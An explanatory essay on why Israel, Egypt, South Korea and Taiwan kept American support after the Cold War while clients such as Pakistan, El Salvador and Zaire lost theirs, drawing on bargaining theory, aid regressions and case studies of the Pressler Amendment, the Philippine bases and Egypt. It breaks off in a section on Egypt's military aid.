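# Why some Cold War clients kept their patron's support after the rivalry ended

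## What did Cold War patrons pay their clients for?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War. It ended between 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. The two superpowers never went to war with each other directly, and did much of their competing through weaker states, acting as their patrons. A patron is a strong state that gives a weaker one, its client, money, arms or protection in return for something the patron wants.

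South Korea was an American client. American troops fought for it in the Korean War of 1950–53 and stayed under a defence treaty, and in the 1960s South Korea sent soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. Angola was a Soviet client. When Portugal gave up the colony in 1975, a Marxist movement, the MPLA, took power with the help of Soviet arms and Cuban troops. The United States came to back the MPLA's enemy, UNITA.

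Many clients lost their patron's support when the Cold War ended. Israel, Egypt, South Korea and Taiwan kept theirs, although the United States no longer had to worry about the Soviet Union winning them over. Explaining this difference requires knowing what the patrons had been getting in return for their support.

### The forms of support

Patrons gave their clients grants, loans, and weapons that were either free or sold on easy credit. They also trained officers, kept troops on the client's soil, promised to defend it, and gave it diplomatic cover, for instance with a veto in the UN Security Council. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler 2025) compiles data on both blocs' aid. The American figures come from the "Greenbook", the US government's record of its foreign assistance, and the Soviet figures come from declassified CIA reports covering economic and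 military aid, technical help and support for education. The average recipient received aid worth more than 2% of its GDP, and many non-aligned countries received aid from both superpowers.

Money alone is a poor measure of a patron's support. By 1989 Egypt and Israel received American grants, while South Korea and Taiwan received protection and access to American arms, which they paid for. A table of aid payments would suggest that Washington had already dropped South Korea and Taiwan, and that they lost nothing when the Cold War ended. A promise of defence may require little of the patron in peacetime but can draw it into a war. Even arms sales at full price count as support if few other sellers dare to supply the buyer.

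Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist theorist of international relations, argued in 1962 that aid was a price for "political services rendered or to be rendered". Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024), a short review of research on Cold War aid, adds his point that giver and receiver both had to pretend the money was for development, so each could end up feeling cheated. The services patrons paid for ranged from military bases and help in a war to votes at the United Nations and the client's own form of government.

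Lee (2022) argues in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War* that before the 1970s, the United States used aid to build up its allies' economies so that they could withstand Communism. That may be part of why South Korea and Taiwan, both large recipients in the early decades, could do without grants by 1989. The view that aid rewarded loyalty fits later decades better, and Lee points out that it rests mostly on data from the 1970s onwards.

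### Denial value and intrinsic value

A client can be valuable to its patron for two reasons. It has intrinsic value if it offers something the patron would want even if no rival would take the client, such as oil or a canal that the patron's navy uses. It has denial value if the patron gains by keeping it out of a rival's hands, and it loses this value once there is no rival.

A client's intrinsic value and its denial value are hard to tell apart while the rivalry lasts, because the patron's spending covers both. Meyer and Wesseler try to infer how highly each superpower must have valued a country's alignment to justify what it spent. They find that the implied values vary with a country's exposure to geopolitical events, such as its distance from a war, and with its access to resources such as oil. Oil would presumably matter even to a patron with no rival. But they estimate the value of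 having a country lean towards one superpower and away from the other, which combines intrinsic and denial value.

*The Communist Bloc and the Foreign Aid Game*, an early game-theoretic treatment, models the two superpowers as active players and a developing country as a passive player that trades influence for credit, grants or technical assistance. Both sides gain because the superpowers, which can afford the aid, value influence more, while the developing country has the opposite ranking. The superpowers value influence abroad so highly because of their mutual hostility, which is the source of denial value. If that is right, they should pay much less for influence once the hostility ends.

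Williams, in *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid*, gets a similar result from a formal model of two donors and two recipients. A donor's impact in a recipient country equals its own aid plus the other donor's aid multiplied by a factor η, which lies between −1 and 1. If the donors share goals, η is positive, and each has reason to give less where the other gives more because the other's aid also advances its own goals. Between adversaries, η is negative. Each donor's aid then offsets part of the other's, so a donor does best to give more wherever its adversary gives more. If the adversary's aid ends, so does the reason for this extra spending. However, Williams fixes each donor's total budget, so the model can show a patron moving money from one recipient to another but not reducing its overall spending.

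In an invented example with arbitrary units, a client has an intrinsic value of 3 to its patron and a denial value of 5, and supporting it costs the patron 2. When a rival is also bidding, the patron would lose 8 if the client defected, so it will pay up to 8. The client can tell each side what the other has offered. If the rival will pay up to 6, the patron must pay slightly more than 6 to keep the client, or just over three times the basic cost.

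Suppose the rival now drops out. Support is still worthwhile, since 3 exceeds 2, so the client keeps it. But the most the patron will pay has fallen from 8 to 3, so the two sides now bargain over a range of 1, from 2 to 3, instead of a range of 6, from 2 to 8. The client has also lost its outside option (what a party can get elsewhere if the present deal ends), so it has no other bidder to help it get a larger share of that smaller range.

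If the same client had an intrinsic value of 1 instead of 3, the patron would have paid up to 6 for it during the rivalry, and an outsider looking at the payments might have thought its support was secure. Without the rival, the client would be worth 1 and cost 2, so the patron would stop supporting it.

### Support and leverage

Leverage, the weaker party's ability to get better terms from the stronger one, is different from support. In the example, the client with an intrinsic value of 3 keeps its support but loses most of its leverage.

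Robert Keohane's "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971), the classic account of leverage from below, describes three ways that governments with a tiny fraction of American power so often got their way in Washington. They bargained formally, government to government; they allied with parts of the American government, such as a military service that wanted to keep a base; and they tried to sway American interest groups and public opinion. The example illustrates formal bargaining, which works best when Washington thinks the ally valuable and fears losing it. A friendly agency or interest group can be useful even without a Soviet bid for the ally, so some of a small ally's influence could outlive the rivalry. James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's list fifty years later from the junior ally's side, and sorts the tactics into bargaining, lobbying and "bonding", which can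 be political or institutional.

The standard account of how much patrons had to pay comes from the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. Their *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007) starts from the premise that leaders want to stay in office. Each leader depends on a winning coalition, the supporters he cannot do without, and draws it from a larger selectorate, the people with some say in who rules. A concession to a foreign donor may lose the leader support at home, and he needs resources to buy that support back. An autocrat with a small coalition can do this cheaply. A democratic leader has far more people to compensate, so he holds out for more aid, and donors become less likely to pay as the price rises. *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009), by the same pair, argues that the deal benefits the leaders on both sides and harms the recipient's citizens.

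Their "Competition and Collaboration in Aid-for-Policy Deals" (2016) adds more than one donor, so the recipient's leader can compare offers. If the donors want opposite policies, a donor has to cover the leader's losses at home and also outbid the other donor. If they want the same policy, they can share the cost of the aid, and the leader can't make them bid against each other. In the invented example, the cost of 2 corresponds to the leader's losses at home, and competition drives the payment up towards 8.

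Luongo (2024), in *Playing Hard to Get*, notes that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory assumes donors know what the recipient wants, and that their 2016 article sets aside whether each side will keep its promise. Luongo drops the assumption about knowledge. Suppose a client would follow the patron's policy without aid, but the patron cannot be sure of this. The client can then feign reluctance, though this does its leader some political harm at home, and sometimes collect aid that a better-informed patron would never have offered. Luongo reports that poor American allies that abstain from or miss more votes in the UN General Assembly go on to receive more aid from the United States and from international institutions it dominates. This is a correlation, and although the analysis includes controls, other causes could explain it. If the mechanism is real, though, a client can have leverage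 over its patron even without a rival patron to turn to.

The historical data do suggest that a second bidder mattered. Meyer and Wesseler place each country on a line from 0 (fully with Moscow) to 1 (fully with Washington) and let both superpowers' payments pull on it. For a country with no leaning of its own, and payments that work equally well for both sides, their formula reduces to

a = cᵝ / (cᵝ + c*ᵝ)

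where a is the position to which the payments pull the country, c is the American payment, c* the Soviet one, and β measures how well payments work. It follows that the effect of a 1% increase in c is proportional to a × (1 − a). That product is 0.25 for a country in the middle and only 0.09 for one that already stands at 0.9, so extra money does the most where the two sides are evenly matched. The full model also includes trade threats, and it predicts that payments peak where the superpowers are about equally strong and stay small where one dominates. The records fit this: neither superpower gave much to Latin America, where American economic power was overwhelming, while Africa, the Middle East and South Asia were the contested regions.

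Meyer and Wesseler also use the model to simulate what happens today if the United States closes its aid agency, USAID, and so largely stops bidding against China. China gives less aid to most countries because their alignment has become cheaper to buy. It gives more to some countries that leaned towards the United States, because it can now win them over. Although these results are simulated, they bear closely on 1991 because they describe how a patron responds when its competitor stops bidding.

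Aid appears to have bought patrons little alignment. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that doubling aid moved a country's alignment by about 2.5% of a standard deviation. In 1986 Congress authorised the US president to restrict aid to states that routinely opposed American positions at the United Nations, but according to Devpolicy, Kegley and Hook found no link between aid and votes over the next three years. Competition is one likely reason, because a threat to cut aid is hard to believe when the donor fears driving the client to its rival. However, both studies measured alignment by votes in the General Assembly. If Luongo is right that clients abstain to make their support seem hard to win, their votes understate their loyalty.

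Wang (2021), in *Bargaining power and U.S. military aid in the post-cold war era*, treats military aid after the Cold War as a sale in which the recipient sells policy to the United States. The recipient tries to raise the amount of aid, and the United States tries to lower it. Wang estimates a baseline from each recipient's characteristics and attributes part of the remaining difference to bargaining. American military aid was 4% below the baseline on average and 6% below at the median, so the United States had a slight edge, though some recipients bargained much better than others. These figures are evidence against the idea that recipients' leverage disappeared everywhere, but they cannot show that it fell without a matching estimate for the Cold War.

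### Lost motive and lost means

American and Soviet clients suffered different shocks between 1989 and 1991. The United States could still pay its clients, but they no longer had denial value, the value of keeping them out of a rival's camp, which had been much of its reason for paying. The Soviet Union no longer had the means to pay, so even a client worth more to Moscow than it cost would have lost its support. Such a client could not easily turn to Washington instead, because Washington was no longer competing for clients.

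A client's loss of Soviet support is therefore weak evidence of its worth, and most of what we can learn about worth has to come from the American side. Even there, the end of the rivalry may not be the whole explanation for lost support. Western development aid dropped substantially in the 1990s, and *Foreign aid. An instrument for fighting communism* lists strained budgets and aid fatigue among the suggested causes, along with the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union's loss of means is also a little hard to separate from its loss of motive, because Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was already winding down the contest in the developing world before the state broke up.

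There are four competing explanations for why some American clients kept their support. The first is that they had intrinsic strategic value, which made them worth supporting with or without a rival. The second is domestic lobbies, organised groups in American politics that made it politically riskier to cut a client off than to go on paying. The third is the institutionalized alliance, one with standing commands, bases, laws, budgets and staff beyond the treaty text, which takes more effort to dismantle than to continue. The fourth is economic integration, meaning trade, investment and supply chains that would make a break costly to both sides.

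The invented example includes a number only for intrinsic value. The other three explanations add the harm that stopping support would do to the patron. If that harm is great enough, support can continue even for a client whose intrinsic value has fallen below 2.

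## Which clients lost support after 1989, and which kept it?

Few clients lost all their support when the Cold War ended, so this section sorts them by comparing 1988, the last full year before communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, with 2000. A client kept its support if the main kind it had in 1988, such as grants or American troops, was still there in 2000. Money counts as still there if the 2000 amount was at least half the 1988 amount, without adjusting for inflation. A case is partial if the main support ended but the client kept another important kind, or a second patron.

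The year 2000 is late enough for aid budgets, which adjust slowly, to reflect decisions made in 1990 or 1991. It is also before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gave Washington new reasons to pay some of its old clients.

### Ten clients in 1988 and 2000

The American figures for 1988 come from *Security Assistance* (1988), a country-by-country account of military aid by the General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency. Those for 2000 come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Foreign Economic and Military Aid by Major Recipient Country* (2008). The 1988 figures cover only military aid, while the 2000 figures also include economic aid, so comparing them makes clients appear to have kept more support than they did. If a client's total aid in 2000 was less than half of its military aid in 1988, it clearly lost support. If the total was higher, these figures alone don't show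 whether its military aid survived.

Neither source covers Soviet aid or American troop numbers abroad, so the table describes these in words. It also describes Taiwan's support in words, because that support was Washington's willingness to sell it arms, not a sum of money.

| Client | Main support in 1988 | Position in 2000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | $1.8 billion in American military grants | $3.8 billion in total American aid | Kept |
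| Egypt | $1.3 billion in American military grants | $2.1 billion in total American aid | Kept |
| South Korea | Defence treaty and American troops | Treaty and troops still there, with somewhat fewer troops | Kept |
| Taiwan | Access to American arms, at its own expense | Access still there | Kept |
| Philippines | $125 million in American military grants, alongside large American bases | $82 million in total American aid; bases closed; defence treaty still in force | Partial |
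| Pakistan | $260 million in American military aid, mostly loans | $19 million in total American aid | Lost |
| El Salvador | $80 million in American military grants, plus economic aid | $35 million in total American aid | Lost |
| Zaire | Western economic aid; $3 million in American military grants | $31 million in total American aid | Lost |
| Cuba | Soviet arms, oil and subsidised trade | Subsidies and free arms gone | Lost |
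| North Korea | Soviet arms, cheap oil and a defence treaty; also Chinese aid and a Chinese treaty | Soviet support gone; Chinese support still there | Partial |

The United States already favored Israel and Egypt in 1988. It lent friendly governments money to buy American arms and waived repayment for a few of them. According to GAO, it waived $3.29 billion that year, and 94% of this went to Israel and Egypt. Both countries still received military aid in 2005. The Census Bureau, which separates it from economic aid for that year, reports $2.20 billion for Israel and $1.29 billion for Egypt. Egypt's sum was almost the same as in 1988, but American prices had risen by about 65%, so it bought roughly two-fifths less. Israel's total for 2000 is unusually high because Congress had added $1.2 billion to help carry out the Wye agreement, a 1998 deal between Israel and the Palestinians. By 2002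 the total was $2.8 billion.

South Korea and Taiwan had almost no aid left to lose. South Korea received $5.5 billion in military grants between 1950 and 1984, but in 1988 it got no American loans for arms and only $1.7 million for training. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Government Foreign Grants and Credits by Type and Country* (2008) lists American grants and credits to South Korea as minus $192 million in 1990 and minus $132 million in 2000, which suggests that South Korea was repaying old loans faster than it received new money.

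The Philippines is harder to classify. Its total aid in 2000 was about two-thirds of its military aid in 1988, which appears to pass the test. But American grants and credits to the country fell from $557 million in 1990 to $20 million in 2000. If those figures are net of repayments, part of the fall may reflect old loans coming due, though hardly all of it. The American bases had closed by 1992, but the two countries' 1951 defence treaty remained in force, so the Philippines counts as having kept partial support.

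American aid to El Salvador paid for the government's war against left-wing guerrillas, which ended in a peace settlement in 1992. American grants and credits fell from $303 million in 1990 to $27 million in 2000, according to *U.S. Government Foreign Grants and Credits by Type and Country*. The end of the Cold War helped to end the fighting, but aid would probably have fallen after any settlement, so the drop is weak evidence of how much Washington valued El Salvador in peacetime.

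Zaire lost support after 1989, even though the American figures rose from $3 million in 1988 to $31 million in 2000. Most of what its president, Mobutu Sese Seko, received was economic aid, and much of it came from other Western governments. Aid from the members of the OECD, the club of rich market economies, fell 86%, from $1.1 billion in 1988 to $152 million in 1992. Rebels overthrew Mobutu in 1997 and renamed the country the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the $31 million in 2000 did not support him.

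Cuba and North Korea had both depended partly on Soviet trade at favourable prices. Moscow stopped subsidising Cuba when the Soviet Union broke up. It began asking North Korea to pay in hard currency, and let their defence treaty lapse in 1996. North Korea had a second patron in China, which kept its own treaty and continued to send food and fuel, but Cuba had no comparable alternative.

### How much depends on the dates and the cases

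If 1988 were compared with 2002, a slightly later end date, the same rule would put Pakistan among the clients that kept their support. Its total American aid rose from $19 million in 2000 to $1,084 million in 2002, after the United States went to war in neighbouring Afghanistan. A client that has lost support can evidently regain it once the patron finds a new use for that client.

Some clients were losing support before the Berlin Wall came down, so the start date of a comparison also matters. GAO records $148 million in military grants to Africa in 1985 and only $25 million in 1988. Sudan's grants fell from $45 million to nothing and Somalia's from $33 million to $5.5 million. El Salvador's fell from $125 million to $80 million over the same three years. The rivalry was already easing under Gorbachev, but pressure on the American budget could also explain these cuts. Whatever the cause,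 a comparison that starts in 1988 leaves them out, and one that starts in 1985 would attribute them to the end of the Cold War even though they came before it.

The ten clients are also not a random sample, so the table can't show what share of all clients lost support. Turkey, which is not in the table, received about $490 million in American military grants and loans in 1988, more than any country except Israel and Egypt. In 2000 its total American aid was $5 million. But Turkey is still in NATO, the American-led alliance, whose promise to defend it was arguably its main support. Whether Turkey lost support therefore depends on whether support is measured by aid or by that promise. Jordan gained aid. It received $28 million in military aid in 1988 and $448 million in total aid in 2000. By then it had made peace with Israel.

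Former US clients lost aid partly because the United States moved much of the money to other countries. Total US foreign aid was $16.0 billion in 1990 and $16.8 billion in 2000, a fall of about a fifth after inflation. According to the Census Bureau, Russia received $719 million in 2000, more than any country except Israel, Egypt and Colombia. Angola, whose government had been a Soviet client, received $105 million, over five times as much as Pakistan.

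### Did aid budgets follow the Soviet threat?

Hand-picked cases cannot separate the effects of the rivalry's end from those of other events in the 1990s. Boschini and Olofsgård tried to separate them statistically in *Foreign Aid* (2001, revised 2005), using data on development aid from 17 Western donors between 1970 and 1997. They measured the threat to the West by the military spending of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, before 1990 and by Russia's military spending afterwards.

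A smaller threat could either reduce aid or increase it. A safer donor needs fewer allies abroad, so it can cut the aid that buys their loyalty. But it can also spend less on its own forces, which leaves more money for fighting poverty overseas. If total aid rises and falls with the threat, the security motive must be stronger than the motive to fight poverty.

In simplified form, their equation is

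ln(aid) = a + b × ln(last year's aid) + c × ln(threat) + d × ln(threat) × N + controls

where N is 1 from 1990 onwards and 0 before. The constant a differs between donors, and the controls include income and population. The coefficient c gives the effect of the threat during the Cold War, d gives the change in that effect after 1990, and c + d gives the effect in the 1990s.

| Version of the model | c (Cold War) | d (change) | c + d (1990s) |
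|---|---|---|---|
| Income and population only | 0.39 | −0.33 | 0.06 |
| Adding the donor's budget balance, unemployment, life expectancy and aid to Eastern Europe | 0.49 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Adding a measure of aid fatigue as well | 0.63 | −0.62 | 0.01 |

Because the variables are logarithms, c compares percentage changes. During the Cold War, a 10% rise in Eastern bloc military spending went with roughly 4 to 6% more Western aid in the same year. Each year's aid also depends on the previous year's, so the effect of a lasting rise builds up to c / (1 − b). With the reported values of b, a lasting 10% rise went with about 12 to 14% more aid. In the 1990s the link was close to zero, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the simplest version of the model.

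The end of the Cold War could have cut aid in two ways, and the change in the coefficient c helps tell them apart. Donors might have kept responding to Moscow's military spending as before, and given less aid because that spending fell. In that case c would have stayed the same. Or they might have stopped treating Moscow's spending as a reason to give aid. The estimates support the second explanation, which is what one would expect if a client's denial value disappears when the rival stops competing for it.

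Boschini and Olofsgård also tested other suggested causes. Donors' budget balances and their new aid to Eastern Europe had no detectable effect. Aid fatigue, measured by how often World Bank projects ended satisfactorily, had a small effect in some versions of the model and none in others. When they ran the model on the United States alone, c was 0.92 and d was −0.89, so American aid moved almost one for one with Eastern bloc spending before 1990 and hardly at all afterwards. They found no significant link in either period for Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which have a reputation for less self-interested aid.

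These results are less solid than they might seem from 459 observations, because the threat was the same for every donor in a given year. The study therefore has only 20 yearly values of the threat from before 1990 and eight from after. When Boschini and Olofsgård allowed for this, the margin of error on the 0.63 grew by about half and the estimate only just passed a lenient test of significance. Controlling for the world economy lowered the estimate to 0.47. The American estimate rests on 27 observations. Still, the pattern held when they used a different source for Soviet military spending and when they removed any one donor, so it seems fair to conclude that the rivalry had raised Western aid budgets.

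### Did American aid stay strategic?

A donor can cut its aid budget but spare its most important clients, so Boschini and Olofsgård used a second dataset on aid to individual recipients from 1970 to 1994, averaged over five-year periods. They called a country strategic if it received American military aid in at least two of the five years, and tested whether strategic countries got more development aid than others of similar income, size, openness, democracy and colonial past.

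The table shows the extra aid associated with strategic status. Standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) are in brackets. The row for all donors uses a different scale from the other rows.

| Donor | Cold War | Change in the 1990s | Implied 1990s effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donors | 0.78 (0.12) | −0.86 (0.51) | −0.08 |
| United States | 31.3 (10.0) | −52.9 (41.6) | −21.6 |
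| Japan | 9.9 (8.0) | −90.7 (34.0) | −80.8 |
| Germany | 8.9 (2.4) | −19.8 (10.5) | −10.9 |
| France | 13.6 (3.4) | +29.2 (14.3) | +42.9 |

Across all donors combined, strategic countries received more aid than others during the Cold War but not in the 1990s. French aid, however, became more closely tied to strategic status. Boschini and Olofsgård write that strategic concerns for the United States "remained as important in the 1990s" and suggest that new concerns had replaced the Soviet one.

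Their American estimate does not support that conclusion. The effect of strategic status fell from 31.3 to −21.6, which taken at face value means that strategic countries went from receiving more American development aid than others to receiving less. But the estimate of the change is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −134 to +29, so the effect could have nearly doubled, stayed the same or turned strongly negative. The authors appear to have read the lack of a statistically significant change as evidence of no change, when they had too little data to tell. Their data covered only one five-year period after 1989, and it began before the Soviet Union had broken up.

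Another result in the same study gives their view some support. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received more American aid both during the Cold War and in the 1990s, and the estimate rose from 0.56 to 4.50 between the two periods, so American aid may well have stayed political. But a country can vote with Washington without being militarily useful to it, and the aid may not have caused the votes.

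Using this study to explain who kept support raises a deeper problem, because it reassessed countries' strategic status for each five-year period. A Cold War client that lost its military aid in 1990 would therefore move into the comparison group, and its loss of development aid would no longer count as a loss by a strategic country. The authors say they would have preferred a direct measure of which countries mattered during the Cold War but could not find one.

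The model also includes separate dummy variables for Israel and Egypt, which absorb whatever is peculiar to each country. This is sensible if the aim is to describe a typical recipient, since two such large outliers could distort the other results. But it means the model doesn't explain how much aid Israel and Egypt received, and they are the two recipients whose survival as clients most needs explaining.

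### Trade, human rights and other motives

If trade discouraged patrons from breaking with their clients, as the economic integration explanation holds, donors should have given more aid to countries that bought their exports. The evidence is mixed. Boschini and Olofsgård found that Japan and France gave more aid to their export markets throughout, and that Germany began to do so in the 1990s. They found no such link for the United States in either period. But Fleck and Kilby (2005), in *How Do Political Changes Influence U.S. Bilateral Aid Allocations?*, studied American aid to 119 countries from 1960 to 1997 and found stronger evidence that commercial importance affected aid than that strategic importance did.

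The two studies may not directly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and Fleck and Kilby also considered who controlled the American government. Neither is a good test of the integration explanation, because South Korea and Taiwan, the clients for which trade is the most plausible reason for continued support, no longer depended on aid.

In *Examining the Goals of US Foreign Assistance in the Post-cold War Period*, Lai (2003) studied American aid in 1991–96, separating the decision to start giving a country aid from how much to give. He found that security still mattered, but that what counted as a security concern was changing with the balance of power. This fits the spending figures, which show that Colombia, a centre of the cocaine trade, had become the third-largest recipient by 2000. It also helps to explain why only some studies find less strategic aid in the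 1990s, because a measure built around Cold War priorities can miss new ones.

Washington might also have dropped clients like Mobutu because it was freer to object to how they ruled once the contest with Moscow was over. Lai found that governments that abused human rights received less aid. But *Human Rights and US Foreign Aid* (Miller 2011), which used data for 1977–2008, found that after the Cold War more economic aid went to governments with poor records. Lai warns that results in this field depend heavily on the choice of statistical method. The two findings also conflict, so they are weak evidence that human rights concerns generally explain why clients lost support.

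*Changing aid regimes?* (Fleck and Kilby, 2010) covers American aid up to 2006, including the start of a new security contest. Fleck and Kilby analysed annual budgets from 1955 onwards and aid to 119 countries, and found that the War on Terror raised the budget by more than is apparent from the raw figures. They also found that the weight Washington gave to recipients' need had risen for 35 years and then began to fall for its core recipients. This is roughly the reverse of what happened after 1989, and Pakistan's return to favour is an example.

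### Support that aid figures miss

All of these studies measure aid, and most measure only economic or development aid, so they miss the support that South Korea and Taiwan relied on. Even the cost of keeping American troops in South Korea falls mainly under the American defence budget. A regression on aid could therefore have failed to detect a complete American withdrawal from either place.

GAO lists several benefits outside the main aid programmes. Washington leased equipment to friendly governments, stockpiled arms for them, sold them surplus weapons and held joint exercises with their forces. It also gave debtors more time to pay. In 1988 it rescheduled $25 million of Zaire's military debt, more than eight times Zaire's military grant for the year. It rescheduled $1.43 billion for Egypt that year, on top of $1.3 billion in new military aid.

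## Why did Egypt keep its aid when Pakistan and the Philippines lost theirs?

If intrinsic strategic value explains which clients kept their support, Washington should have kept paying after 1991 for services it still needed and stopped paying for the rest. Egypt, Pakistan and the Philippines are a reasonable test because all three received American military aid in 1988 and owed much of it to geography. Egypt controls the Suez Canal and borders Israel; Pakistan borders Afghanistan, which Soviet troops occupied until 1989; and the Philippines faces Vietnam, where the Soviet navy had a base.

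### Pakistan and the Pressler Amendment

The United States had already cut off most aid to Pakistan once, in April 1979, when President Jimmy Carter acted because Pakistan was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium, a step towards a bomb. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress suspended the law that Carter had applied. Pakistan had not given up its plant, but the United States was now sending arms through Pakistan to the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army.

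The Pressler Amendment of 1985 barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Its backers meant it partly to preserve the aid, because some senators wanted a stricter test. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush made the certification every year until 1989, although American intelligence had been following Pakistan's progress towards a bomb for years.

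In October 1990 President Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, so US aid stopped halfway through a second six-year package worth about $4 billion. The United States also refused to deliver F-16 fighters for which Pakistan had already paid some $650 million.

By the time Bush cut Pakistan off in 1990, it had become both less useful to Washington and closer to a bomb, and we can't tell from the events of that year alone which mattered more. The usual explanation is that Washington needed Pakistan less once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and so could enforce its own law. This only partly fits the dates. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, but Bush still certified Pakistan that October, when a Soviet-backed government was holding out in Kabul and the United States was still arming its enemies. Pakistan's nuclear programme also seems to have advanced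 between then and the cutoff. American officials came to believe that it had made the metal cores for bombs during a crisis with India in the spring of 1990.

At the other turning points, US aid to Pakistan tracked Washington's need for Pakistani territory much more closely than it tracked the state of the nuclear programme. Washington punished Pakistan for its enrichment plant in 1979 but overlooked the plant in 1981, and the main change in between was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Pakistan's open nuclear tests in 1998 brought further sanctions. President George W. Bush lifted many of these soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan, and large-scale aid resumed. Pakistan therefore got far more aid as a declared nuclear power than it had in the 1990s, when its arsenal was still unacknowledged.

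In the 1980s, Washington paid Pakistan mainly for a supply route, not to keep it out of the Soviet camp, so Pakistan's value was not quite denial value. But the route was worth little without a Soviet army at the other end, so this value also depended on the rival. A client that offers a real service can look intrinsically useful during a rivalry and still become dispensable when the rivalry ends.

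The Pressler Amendment also lacked a waiver, so a president who wanted to keep aiding Pakistan for national security reasons had to make the required certification even if he believed it was false. Congress has attached conditions to Egypt's aid too, but it has let the administration waive them.

### The Philippine bases

The Philippines hosted two of the largest American bases overseas, Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay. The agreement that allowed them was due to expire in September 1991. Under the 1987 constitution, adopted after the fall of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, foreign bases could stay beyond that date only under a treaty approved by the Philippine Senate.

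In 1988 Washington promised $481 million a year for the last two years of the old bases agreement. In talks on a new one, it reportedly offered about $360 million a year for both bases, Clark and Subic, while Manila asked for $825 million. On 15 June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano near Clark, erupted and covered the base in ash, and the US Air Force decided to abandon it. That August the two governments signed a treaty that covered only Subic, for ten years, at $203 million a year.

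The treaty needed 16 votes in the 24-member Philippine Senate. On 16 September, senators voted 12 to 11 against it, even though President Corazon Aquino had campaigned for it. The two governments then tried to agree on a gradual withdrawal. When those talks failed, the Philippine government told the Americans to be out by the end of 1992, and the last of them left Subic that November.

The Philippine Senate ended the bargain against the wishes of both governments. Washington still wanted Subic and was willing to pay for it, so the Philippines is a poor example of a client dropped by its patron.

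The end of the Cold War did affect how much the United States was willing to pay. If the reported offer is accurate, the price for both bases had fallen by a quarter before the volcano erupted. The Soviet Union was withdrawing most of its forces from Cam Ranh Bay, its base in Vietnam, so the United States had less to defend against. In the invented example from the first section, losing the rival lowers the most the patron will pay. If the least the client will accept rises at the same time, there may be no price that both will accept.

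That minimum had probably risen in the Philippines, because Marcos could make a deal that suited his own circle, while the senators of 1991 had to defend their vote in public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory predicts such a rise. No one knows whether $481 million a year would have won over five more senators. Several opponents regarded the bases as a leftover of American colonial rule and might have voted no at any price.

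Subic also proved replaceable. The US Navy moved its repair and supply work to Japan, Guam and Singapore, and kept operating in the western Pacific.

The 1951 defence treaty survived because it stays in force indefinitely unless one side gives a year's notice to end it. In the early 1990s it placed almost no burden on Washington, since no one seemed likely to attack the Philippines. In 1995 China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims, and afterwards Washington and Manila began to rebuild their military ties. An agreement signed in 1998 let American troops visit again, and another in 2014 gave them the use of Philippine bases.

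### What Egypt still had to offer

In the autumn of 1990, as aid to Pakistan stopped, Bush asked Congress to cancel about $7 billion that Egypt owed for American arms. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August, and Egypt had agreed to send troops to defend Saudi Arabia. It eventually sent about 35,000, which made it harder to describe the war as a Western attack on an Arab country. Congress approved the cancellation before the fighting began in January 1991. The cancellation was worth less than $7 billion to Egypt, which was already having trouble paying, but it was still a very large favour to a client that could no longer turn to the Soviet Union for support.

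Egypt's location also made it valuable to the United States during the Gulf War. In a late-1990s review of the aid for The Washington Institute, a think tank, Robert Satloff and Patrick Clawson describe an American supply line to the Persian Gulf that ran through Egypt. They report that American aircraft flew 200,000 sorties across the country during the Gulf crisis. That figure seems too high, since the whole coalition flew little more than 100,000 in the war itself, but the route was certainly important. During another crisis with Iraq in 1997, Egypt let the aircraft carrier *George Washington* through the Suez Canal in 12 hours, faster than ever before.

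If the canal were closed to American warships, they would have to sail around southern Africa to get from the Mediterranean to the Gulf. This is still a concern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026), a background report for members of Congress, several American warships reportedly used the canal in early 2026 as President Donald Trump built up forces near Iran. The war with Iran began that February.

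Egypt also sent its own soldiers abroad. Satloff and Clawson list deployments to Zaire in 1977, to prop up Mobutu, and to Somalia in 1992 and Bosnia in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

But Washington was mainly paying for peace between Egypt and Israel, which fought four wars between 1948 and 1973 and signed a treaty in 1979. Without Egypt, which has by far the largest population in the Arab world, Israel's other neighbours had little hope of winning a conventional war. American administrations have since justified the aid as a way to sustain the treaty and keep up cooperation with the Egyptian military, neither of which depended on rivalry with the Soviet Union.

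American arms also gave Washington some control over how Egypt used its forces. Satloff and Clawson cite research by their colleague Kenneth Pollack, who found that Egypt wanted to bomb Khartoum in 1995 after Sudan was complicit in an attempt to kill President Hosni Mubarak. Washington forbade its personnel to help, and Egypt called off the raid because it could not manage the logistics alone.

### Four decades at $1.3 billion

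Egypt's military aid comes through Foreign Military Financing (FMF), the American programme that gives foreign governments money to buy mostly American arms. The aid reached $1.3 billion a year in 1986, according to *Should Washington Withhold Aid to Egypt?* (*Middle East Quarterly*, 2014). *What Are U.S. Military Dollars Buying in Egypt?* (*Foreign Policy*, 2026) dates that level from 1987, when the two governments agreed to build American Abrams tanks jointly in Egypt. The baseline then stayed the same for decades.

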